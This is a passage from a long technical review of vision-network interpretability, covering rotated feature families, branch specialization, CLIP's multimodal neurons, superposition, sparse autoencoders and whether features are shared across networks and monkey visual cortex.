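Here *X* is the picture, f(X)_c is the output grid of neuron *c*, and *S* is the correlation between two grids. A separate invariance score compares the neuron only with itself, so it is high for symmetrical features that need no rotated copies. The researchers checked the method on two small networks with hand-made filters, one built to be invariant and the other equivariant, and got the expected result for both.

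They then trained a seven-layer network on handwritten digits. In its early and middle layers, rotation equivariance was much higher than invariance, so the network had mostly learned rotated versions of a feature in separate neurons. This barely changed when the training digits were rotated, or when the network also had to report the rotation. The result supports the OpenAI team's observation that rotated families form without anyone designing them and are more common early in a network. But part of the gap may come from the measure, because the best match among all the neurons in a layer will be fairly good even by chance.

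Bruintjes and colleagues also found that narrower networks learned more equivariance to shifts of the picture, which suggests that equivariance comes from having to represent pictures compactly. Convolutional networks had more equivariance in their intermediate layers than vision transformers did.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, seem to have found the opposite. Across hundreds of trained networks, larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, and transformers could surpass convolutional networks. Their measure is different, however. For a classifier with *K* outputs, it is the average over pictures of

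‖ d/dt f(T_t x) at t = 0 ‖² / K

where T_t shifts or rotates the picture by a small amount *t*. It captures how much the final answer changes when the picture moves very slightly, and a score of zero means no change. A network can do well on this without having any rotated copies of its neurons. The two studies are therefore compatible, but only the one by Bruintjes and colleagues bears directly on neuron families.

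### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

ImageNet has about a hundred labels for kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues described a four-layer circuit of such neurons. For three layers, it has two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Both pathways then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The team called this motif "unioning over cases", in which the network detects two cases separately and then combines them.

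A simplified version of the circuit shows what the inhibition does. Let *l* and *r* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. After mutual inhibition, the pathways output max(0, l − r) and max(0, r − l). A neuron that adds them receives |l − r|, the same calculation as in the complex Gabor filter. If a left-facing head gives *l* = 5 and *r* = 1, the neuron receives 4, and a right-facing head with those values swapped also gives 4. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout with *l* = *r* = 3 gives 0. Olah and colleagues compared the circuit to the logical operation XOR because the neuron responds to either orientation but not to both at once.

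The grids of weights suggest that the network detects how eyes, fur and a snout are arranged, not just their presence. Some neurons in the circuit detect a head with a neck, and the head excites them only when it is on the correct side. Where the pathways merge, the excitatory weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

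The evidence is stronger for what the final neuron detects than for how the circuit works. Feature visualization and photographs both support the claim that the neuron detects dog heads in various poses. Olah and colleagues suggested adding dog heads rendered from a 3D model but gave no results. Their account of the inhibition and merging comes from reading the weights. It is plausible, but they also noted more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, so a jumble of dog parts might still excite the final neuron.

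The experiment that removed a neuron for right-facing heads with necks supports the existence of a separate right-facing case, but it didn't test whether the pathways inhibit each other. Setting the inhibitory weights to zero would test that, but the thread contains no such experiment. If the account is correct, removing the inhibition should make neurons in the left-facing pathway respond to right-facing heads as well.

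### Features that gather in branches

Circuits of this size are tiny compared with the network, and two of the last articles in the thread are about larger structures. *Branch Specialization* starts with AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Its designers split the first layers into two branches so they could train the network on two graphics processors. After training, one branch contained black-and-white edge filters and the other contained detectors for broad areas of colour.

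The same division appeared when the team retrained AlexNet, when it trained other networks with two early branches, and when it used photographs of places instead of ImageNet. In AlexNet's later layers, the pattern was so faint that the team couldn't rule out having imagined it.

InceptionV1's four-branch modules provide clearer cases. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has 32 of the 256 neurons but contains all nine that detect a contrast between colour and black and white. If families were spread at random, the probability of this would be

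(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 neurons. The probability of this happening by chance is below 10⁻²⁰. The team chose these families after studying the neurons, which makes the figures somewhat too impressive, but no reasonable correction for this would make chance a plausible explanation.

Besides chance, window size could explain the specialization, because the 5×5 branches have the largest windows and curves may need a large window. The team replied that mixed3a and mixed3b contain similar features at the same scale, so if window size were the whole explanation, both 5×5 branches should have specialized in the same things. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't rule out window size as a partial cause. AlexNet is better evidence because its two branches have the same design.

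The team also asked whether branches create the division or only make an existing one visible. It examined versions of InceptionV1 whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. It took the absolute values of the weights between them, |W|, and used singular value decomposition, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simpler patterns, starting with the most important:

|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

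Each *u* assigns a number to every neuron in one layer, each *v* does the same for the other layer, and σ is the pattern's strength. Neurons with similar numbers tend to connect to similar neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, both in a network trained on ImageNet and in one trained on places. The next strongest seemed to separate fine detail from coarse.

This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide its features by level of detail. The team then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch came to specialize in fine black-and-white detail, one in medium and mostly black-and-white detail, one in medium colour detail and one in coarse colour. Because the team made the prediction before seeing the result, the result is more convincing than a pattern found afterwards, though it comes from one small network.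 The team suggests that branches specialize because each half of a branch makes the other more likely to develop related features during training, but this is still a guess.

### Stripes in the last layer

Ludwig Schubert found another large-scale structure by accident and thought it was a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes this structure as horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of several networks. The researchers reduced each neuron's weights to three factors and displayed these as red, green and blue to make the stripes visible. The stripes mean the weights vary with height but hardly at all from left to right.

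InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19 all have the stripes, but AlexNet doesn't. Like InceptionV1, most modern networks average each neuron's final grid, which discards all information about position. AlexNet skips this step. Petrov and colleagues therefore suspected that the stripes help preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise destroy. They built a simplified network and changed one thing at a time:

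| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal stripes in the last layer, and usually in the two before it |
| Rotate all the pictures by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| Remove the final averaging | No stripes |
| Average only along each row | No stripes in the last layer, but clear ones in the layer before |

The rotation rules out a programming error and shows that the stripes come from the photographs, where up and down matter more than left and right. Removing the averaging is a less clean test because it also gives the final step 49 numbers from each 7×7 grid instead of one. That step needs 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted its training pictures. The result of averaging only along rows surprised the researchers, and their explanation doesn't easily account for it.

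They then retrained the three well-known networks with the rotation and without the averaging. Rotation changed the stripes in all three. Removing the averaging eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19.

These are among the best-controlled experiments in the thread, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and watched the effect. They show that upright photographs determine the direction of the stripes and that averaging contributes to the stripes in most of the networks, but not what the stripes do. Testing that would require preventing the stripes from forming while keeping the averaging, then checking whether the network gets worse at using vertical position. The researchers could not tell whether the stripes were good or bad for the network, and made no recommendation based on them.

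### Neurons for people and themes

All these features describe what a picture looks like. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported neurons that respond to a person or theme in almost any form. They studied CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match internet pictures with their accompanying text. They examined the last convolutional layer of the image network, mostly with the tools they had used on InceptionV1.

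Neuron 244 in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text. Goh and colleagues compared the CLIP neurons to cells that neuroscientists had found in the human brain in 2005, one of which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Other CLIP neurons respond to emotions, holidays, art styles and regions of the world. CLIP's training probably explains this, since matching a news photograph with its caption is hard without recognizing who is in it.

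The researchers inspected a seemingly random sample of 50 neurons and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 6%. The interval accounts for the small sample size but not for the researchers again judging their own interpretations.

The team tested a few neurons more thoroughly. For one that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images from across its activation range. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

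A neuron for part of Africa shows why weaker activations matter. The team labelled more than 400 images without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Flags, country names and similar symbols produced the strongest activations, but the much more common medium activations seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. The top images alone would have suggested that the neuron responds only to national symbols. OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, also reported a neuron that links the Middle East with terrorism and one that links immigration with Latin America.

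Because these neurons respond to writing as well as objects, the team predicted that adding text to a picture would change its label, and it did. One neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding such text to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. When the team wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. The attack also works with handwritten words in a photograph. These results confirm that writing can override what else is in the picture, but they don't prove that the neurons the team had named are solely responsible.

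In another test, the researchers built an ImageNet classifier that used an average of only three CLIP neurons per label. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of pictures. That is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing, so small groups of these neurons carry a lot of information about objects.

CLIP recognizes some things that no single neuron represents. It represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of neurons. It can often identify a photograph as San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but OpenAI looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and didn't find one. Combining neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city" didn't seem to explain the ability either. The researchers suspected that the information lies in a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated pattern.

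## Neurons with several meanings, and how they are taken apart

Some neurons have several unrelated meanings, the reverse of a concept with no neuron of its own, such as San Francisco in CLIP. In InceptionV1, neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, or 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered such polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their project.

A neuron might only look polysemantic because researchers have missed a feature its images share. Headlights and a cat's eyes, for instance, are both pairs of shiny dots. Olah and colleagues rejected this explanation for 4e:55 because feature visualization produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler shared feature. This is fairly good evidence, though people still have to judge whether those things are unrelated. The team didn't count the neuron that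 detects dog heads facing either way as polysemantic, because the different pictures it responds to all show dog heads.

The observation that a neuron can have several meanings is older than the circuits project. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons. Neuroscientists call the same thing mixed selectivity and have had the tools to study it for only a decade or two.

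Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings could explain the single weight between them. For example, if 4e:55 strongly excites a later neuron that responds to both taxis and tabby cats, the weight might exist because car fronts are evidence of taxis, because cat faces are evidence of tabbies, or both. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible interpretations. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features, or to train networks that have no polysemantic neurons.

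### A car detector spread over dog detectors

The circuit around the car detector in mixed4c gave the team a clue to how these neurons arise. This detector seems to be clean, since its inputs from window and wheel detectors explain its response. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly seem to detect other things, especially dogs, instead of keeping it in a clean car detector.

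Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c before mixing them again. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons by letting the network represent cars without a dedicated neuron. A car would activate several dog detectors in a combination that a dog does not produce, so a later layer could still distinguish the two as long as they don't appear together.

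The circuit is evidence against the idea that the network can't separate cars from dogs, but it doesn't show that mixing the two helps. One way to test whether it helps would be to widen the layer, retrain the network and see whether cars get their own neuron. Olah and colleagues didn't report such an experiment.

### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. Take two neurons and three features, and give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

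d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have the values x₁, x₂ and x₃, the two neurons together hold the sum

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃

Both neurons are polysemantic because the first changes with all three features and the second with two. To keep the arithmetic simple, the layer has no ReLU of its own, so its values can be negative.

The next layer reads feature *i* back by computing max(0, dᵢ · h), where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

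| Active features (value 1) | Three readouts before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout recovers it exactly, because the overlap produces only negative errors and the ReLU removes them. When two are active, the readout recovers each at half its strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the layer's activations are zero.

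Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. The average squared error of the triangle is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each, ignore the third, and always guess its average value. If each feature is active with probability *p*, this has an error of *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.05, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048, twelve times as large. The triangle does better with rare features because it makes errors only when at least two are active at once, and the probability of that falls much faster than *p*. The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3, and for more common features it is better to ignore one.

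A layer of *n* neurons can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. In a layer of 512 neurons, the size of mixed4c, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

### What the toy models showed

The triangle shows that such an arrangement can work, but not that training would ever find it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on very small networks. Olah, who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, was one of the authors. They generated artificial data in which each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze *n* features into a smaller number of hidden values, *m*, and then recover them:

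h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*. Training minimized

Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance that the researchers had assigned to feature *i*.

In one experiment, the network had two hidden values in which to store five features of different importance. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had hidden values, however rarely the features were active.

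The changes were often abrupt. With two features and a single hidden value, Elhage and colleagues varied the rarity of both features and the importance of the second. The second feature jumped between three states, in which the network ignored it, stored it in superposition, or gave it the hidden value to itself. They also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

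Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. When the researchers trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden values, the shares clustered at fractions such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons respectively. They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model.

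The researchers did not have to interpret neurons in these experiments, because they chose the features and know exactly where they are. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare and a ReLU can remove small errors. But the researchers chose conditions that favour superposition, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

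One proposed explanation for why InceptionV1 has both clean curve detectors and neurons with several meanings, like 4e:55, is that two effects compete. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special among all possible directions and encourages features to line up with them. Superposition instead encourages features to spread across several neurons. Which effect is stronger would depend on the layer and the feature.

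### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The directions are at right angles, so the next layer can read both features perfectly even when both are active. But the first neuron responds to both features because their directions don't line up with the neurons. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the directions of the features. The directions must overlap, and a single method of reading them must recover each feature to within a stated error. A list of what excites one neuron isn't enough to establish either condition.

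Neurons may also acquire several meanings by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues used theory and experiments to show that this can happen even when a network has plenty of neurons for every feature. The random starting weights sometimes assign several features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap. They proposed this as a cause in addition to superposition, and both may occur in the same network.

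If networks mix features because they have too few neurons, wider networks should mix them less, whereas overlaps that arise by chance could persist at any width. In experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, people found larger vision networks no easier to interpret, which fits the chance explanation. It also fits a shortage of neurons, if larger networks use their extra neurons to learn more features.

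Either explanation could also account for the car circuit. The mixing may be useful to the network, as Olah and colleagues believed, or it may be left over from the random weights that connect the future car and dog detectors when training begins. If cars and dogs seldom appear together, an accidental overlap does little harm, so training does little to remove it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than neurons, researchers need to find the directions that represent them without knowing the features in advance. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on the activations of one layer while the original network stays unchanged. It comes close to the "unfolding" that the circuits team had hoped for.

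Let *x* be the list of a layer's activations at one position in the picture. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list of learned features, and then rebuilds *x* from them:

f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The weights e_i and the constant c_i determine when learned feature *i* is active, and d_i is its direction in the layer. Training adjusts all of these, along with *b*, to minimize

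‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The autoencoder's training loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The penalty includes the length of each feature's direction because training could otherwise reduce it by making the directions long and the activations tiny.

Without the penalty, many different sets of directions would reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose only feature 2 of the triangle is active, so the layer's activations are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with a learned direction along d₂ can reconstruct them with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. If its directions instead run along the axes of the two neurons, it needs two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. The penalty therefore favours directions that activations lie along.

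The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate every feature slightly. For a feature of strength 1, the estimate f that minimizes (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2. More seriously, the autoencoder can create polysemantic features of its own, because merging features can reduce the penalty. If two perpendicular features of strength 1 are often active together, the penalty each time is 2λ with separate directions but only 1.41λ with a single direction halfway between them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyzes this kind of problem theoretically. It finds that the mixing depends on how often two features are active together, whether or not this is more often than chance would predict.

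Even with perfect directions, some weights between features would be misleading. If a later neuron uses d₁ as its weights to detect feature 1 of the triangle, it also receives −0.5 from feature 2, although the two features are unrelated. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central issue for explaining a network's circuits in general and not just its behaviour on one example.

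### Back to InceptionV1

In 2024, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the circuits team had catalogued. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favouring positions with large activations because most positions, such as those in the background, produce small ones. She trained each autoencoder on five billion activations. In mixed3b, she used only the 5×5 branch, which contains the layer's curve-related neurons.

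The mixed3b autoencoder learned combinations of neurons that filled gaps between the known curve detectors. Some of its other features closely matched the known detectors. Gorton's tests with drawn curves are good evidence for the new detectors, because the autoencoder had learned only from photographs.

Other learned features helped explain neurons that had been hard to interpret. The circuits team could not categorize neuron 44 of conv2d1. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to object boundaries, more strongly when one side has fur. The autoencoder seemed to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle.

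Gorton's most detailed example is one of the "double curve" detectors. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of its two angles and a third that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was an artifact of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This fits her suspicion, but a stronger penalty also changes which solutions training favors, so the trend alone can't show whether InceptionV1 itself uses a double-curve feature.

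She presented these results as examples from an early study and did not claim to have shown systematically that they are typical. She tested only what the features respond to, and did not remove any of the new curve features from the network to see whether later circle or spiral detectors depend on them.

A comparison with random directions would also have helped. Shi and colleagues describe research in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Radial plots are a more specific test than a general score, but many random mixtures of neighbouring curve detectors would presumably also respond to curves.

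### Finding symmetric families automatically

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search for families of rotated features in mixed3b. Gorton made 32 versions of each picture, using 16 rotations and their mirror images. Her modified autoencoder takes the layer's activations for the original picture and predicts the activations for all 32 versions. Each learned feature therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version.

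Rotating or flipping the picture only rearranges these blocks. To compare two features, Gorton tried every rearrangement *g* and kept the best match:

S_ij = max_g cos(d_i, g · d_j)

Curve detectors at different angles get a high score because rotating one produces another. A plot of the features by similarity showed clusters that largely matched the families in the 2020 catalogue. One cluster ran gradually from sharp corners to gentler divots.

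The blocks also show a feature's symmetry. A line detector's blocks repeat after 180 degrees, since a line looks the same upside down, while a curve detector's blocks repeat only after a full turn. The method found these symmetries without any labels for lines or curves.

An ordinary autoencoder separated the families less clearly, but the comparison was uneven because Gorton scored it with a plain similarity measure, which treats rotated copies of a feature as different. Some of the new training method's advantage may therefore come from the score.

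### When a feature is more than one direction

A larger autoencoder might find more curve detectors. If InceptionV1 represents curves as one continuous shape, as *Structuring Sparsity* argues, the additional detectors could just be smaller pieces of that shape.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle, a simple example of a manifold (a smooth, continuous shape). A circle needs only two dimensions, but as the number of learned features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each feature covered a smaller arc and the total loss kept falling slightly. Gorton's new curve detectors might likewise be additional features along a ring that the original ten detectors already partly covered.

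Tiling could use up learned features that would otherwise find something new. To model this, the researchers assumed that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when the autoencoder devotes *n* learned features to it. If β is smaller than α, an autoencoder with *N* learned features discovers a number of real ones proportional to

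N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The exponent is below 1, so a growing share of the learned features goes to dividing common shapes into finer tiles. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was continuous, an autoencoder with 100 million learned features found just 3 million real ones.

This may not happen much in practice. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, as they would if the feature's strength varied, the loss stopped improving after about two learned features per dimension. Michaud and colleagues considered this case more realistic.

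The researchers also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b. A meaningful share of the features had a neighbour that pointed in almost the same direction. Tiling would produce such neighbours, but so would duplication, because two identical features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. The researchers could not tell which was the cause.

### Different runs, different features

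A more basic problem is that training the same autoencoder twice can give different results. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, ran the training four times on the same data from several large vision models, changing only the random starting point. They then paired the directions from two runs as well as possible and measured the average similarity:

stability = max_π (1/n) Σ_i cos(d_i, d′_π(i))

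Here π pairs the *n* directions of one run with those of the other. Identical sets would score 1. For an autoencoder trained on DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, the score was about 0.5.

Fel and colleagues took the average of 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the features reappear and half are new. It could also mean that every feature reappears in a considerably altered form. In one example, the second most important feature for recognizing rabbits had no good match in another run, where the closest direction had a similarity of 0.58. Either way, two runs might lead a researcher to different explanations of how a model recognizes rabbits.

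To fix this, they required each learned direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. This keeps the directions inside the region that the data occupy. The constraint made the results about as stable as those of older, simpler methods, and a slightly looser version reconstructed the activations as well as standard autoencoders did. Features must be stable to serve as parts of a circuit, but stability doesn't prove that they are the ones the network uses, because a restrictive method could produce the same wrong features every time.

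*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a more optimistic explanation for the differences between runs. If a network represents something as a continuous shape, two autoencoders can divide that shape among their features differently and both still capture it correctly. Individual features would then be partly arbitrary, but a whole group of them could still be meaningful.

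The evidence comes mainly from a language model and artificial data, so it is still a conjecture that the findings apply to vision networks. In the artificial data, the researchers knew the true shapes and could vary how many learned features were active at once. With about four active, a small fixed group of directions captured each shape well. With many more, redundant features fired together and individual features became less specific.

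Bhalla and colleagues could still recover the shapes afterwards by finding learned features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They consider this the best current option for real networks, but unreliable, because some of the learned features have mixed selectivity themselves.

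## Whether other networks and animal brains learn the same features

The circuits team's third claim, universality, is that different networks learn the same features and connect them in the same way.

### Correlated neurons, shared features and shared circuits

The weakest resemblance between two networks is correlation, where a neuron in one network tends to fire at the same pictures as a neuron in the other. Earlier studies had found many such pairs, but Olah and colleagues didn't consider them conclusive, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show dogs and 10 show other furry things. If one neuron fires at all 110 and the other fires only at the dogs, their correlation is about 0.95, even though only the first would fire at a picture of a fur coat.

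The claim that both neurons detect the same feature is stronger. To support it, researchers have to work out what each neuron responds to, as the team did for 3b:379. The strongest claim is that both networks also build the feature with the same circuit. To support that, researchers must find matching features in several layers of each network, with the same pattern of weights between them.

By 2020 the team had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, as well as in InceptionV1. It had also seen a few low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such features were typical.

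A year later, in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues described in more detail the detectors that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. They found these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, as single neurons and not just as combinations of neurons. In each network, the detectors together covered the full circle of orientations. They also appeared at similar depths, about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and 33% of the way through the two Inception networks. These figures make the match look more precise than it is, because AlexNet has so few layers that a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

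The researchers also had some evidence of a shared circuit. They split the detectors' input weights into two factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, as they had in InceptionV1. Each time, one factor's synthesized image showed a fine pattern and the other's showed a coarse one, and the two factors had nearly opposite weights at each position. This is better evidence than correlated neurons, because unrelated detectors would be unlikely to share this structure. But it covers only one step of the circuit, and the researchers identified the factors in the other networks from synthesized images alone.

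All these networks are convolutional, and all learned to label photographs. The team didn't report how many networks it had searched without success. In the AlexNet trained on places, it found only "candidate" detectors for three orientations. Researchers reported curve detectors in vision transformers in 2025, which makes the evidence for them somewhat broader.

### Scores for whole layers

Many later studies compare whole layers instead of single features. Researchers show the same pictures to two networks and calculate how similar the responses are. One common score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

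CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The table *X* has a row for each picture and a column for each neuron in one layer. Each entry is the neuron's response to that picture minus its average response. *Y* is the same kind of table for the other network, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one layer's responses are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. This can happen even if no neuron in one layer matches any neuron in the other, so a high score doesn't show that both networks have a curve-detecting neuron.

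In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks become more alike as they grow because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. Gröger and colleagues challenged it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that similarity scores are inflated for large networks and for comparisons that combine results from many layers. They corrected for this by permutation, shuffling the inputs so that the responses being compared no longer came from the same input, and measuring how high the score got by chance.

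After this correction, CKA and similar scores largely stopped rising with the size of the networks. Measures based on nearest neighbours kept rising. A typical one is

(1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) is the set of *k* pictures whose responses in the first network are closest to those for picture *i*, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second. If *k* is 10 and the networks typically share six of the ten, the score is 0.6. Larger networks therefore agree more about which pictures are most alike, but not about how far apart the pictures are.

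Raw similarity scores can also be high between untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. It argues that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design, and that training makes them less alike. A high score therefore doesn't prove shared learning. But the shared design doesn't necessarily explain the 0.612, because trained networks may be similar for different reasons than untrained ones.

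Researchers still disagree about what this evidence shows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it acknowledges that similarity measures are inconsistent and that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation and that a better test would examine how a network uses its representations in a task.

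One such test is to connect part of one network to part of another and see whether the combination works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies it to networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Parts from different networks, connected by a simple transformation, could work together well enough to recover planning performance. Networks built on vision transformers also became more alike during training, while one built on a ResNet remained different from them. The tests covered only five simulated control tasks, but they suggest that a network's design limits how similar its representations become to those of other networks.

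*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to the circuits team's claim, because it looks for individual concepts that several vision networks share. Its method learns one set of features for all the networks, instead of learning a set for each and matching them afterwards. Two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn noticeably different features, so a poor match between sets from different networks may not mean that the networks differ. A common set could make the networks look more alike than they are, because it favours features they share, so researchers also need to measure how much of each network it fails to explain.

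These comparisons make it plausible that vision networks have much in common. But the evidence that they share particular features, such as curve detectors, still comes mostly from people inspecting a few networks.

### Looking for network features in animals

Olah and colleagues thought that if universality held across artificial networks, it might extend to brains. Curve detectors were poor evidence for this because neuroscientists already believed that animals had them. The team wrote that finding a feature in a network first and then discovering it in an animal would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. They reported that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

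In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from three macaques, covering 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, an intermediate area. They trained networks to predict the neurons' responses, then used these networks to find the pictures that most excited and most suppressed each neuron. Many V4 neurons preferred curved contours, textures or shapes resembling eyes, much like neurons in the third to fifth layers of InceptionV1.

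The V4 result may be circular. To predict these neurons' responses, the researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify images and trained only a final step on the recordings. A picture synthesized through that network could show the network's features as well as the monkey's. They reduced this concern by testing the pictures on a different network trained only on the recordings. It also predicted strong responses, though this test used a second model and not the animals.

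Franke and colleagues also found that many neurons are excited by one kind of picture and suppressed by another. Similarly, curves at the opposite angle inhibit InceptionV1's curve detectors. The ReLU hides this inhibition, whereas a biological neuron that fires steadily at rest can visibly slow down.

### Two-part neurons in the mouse

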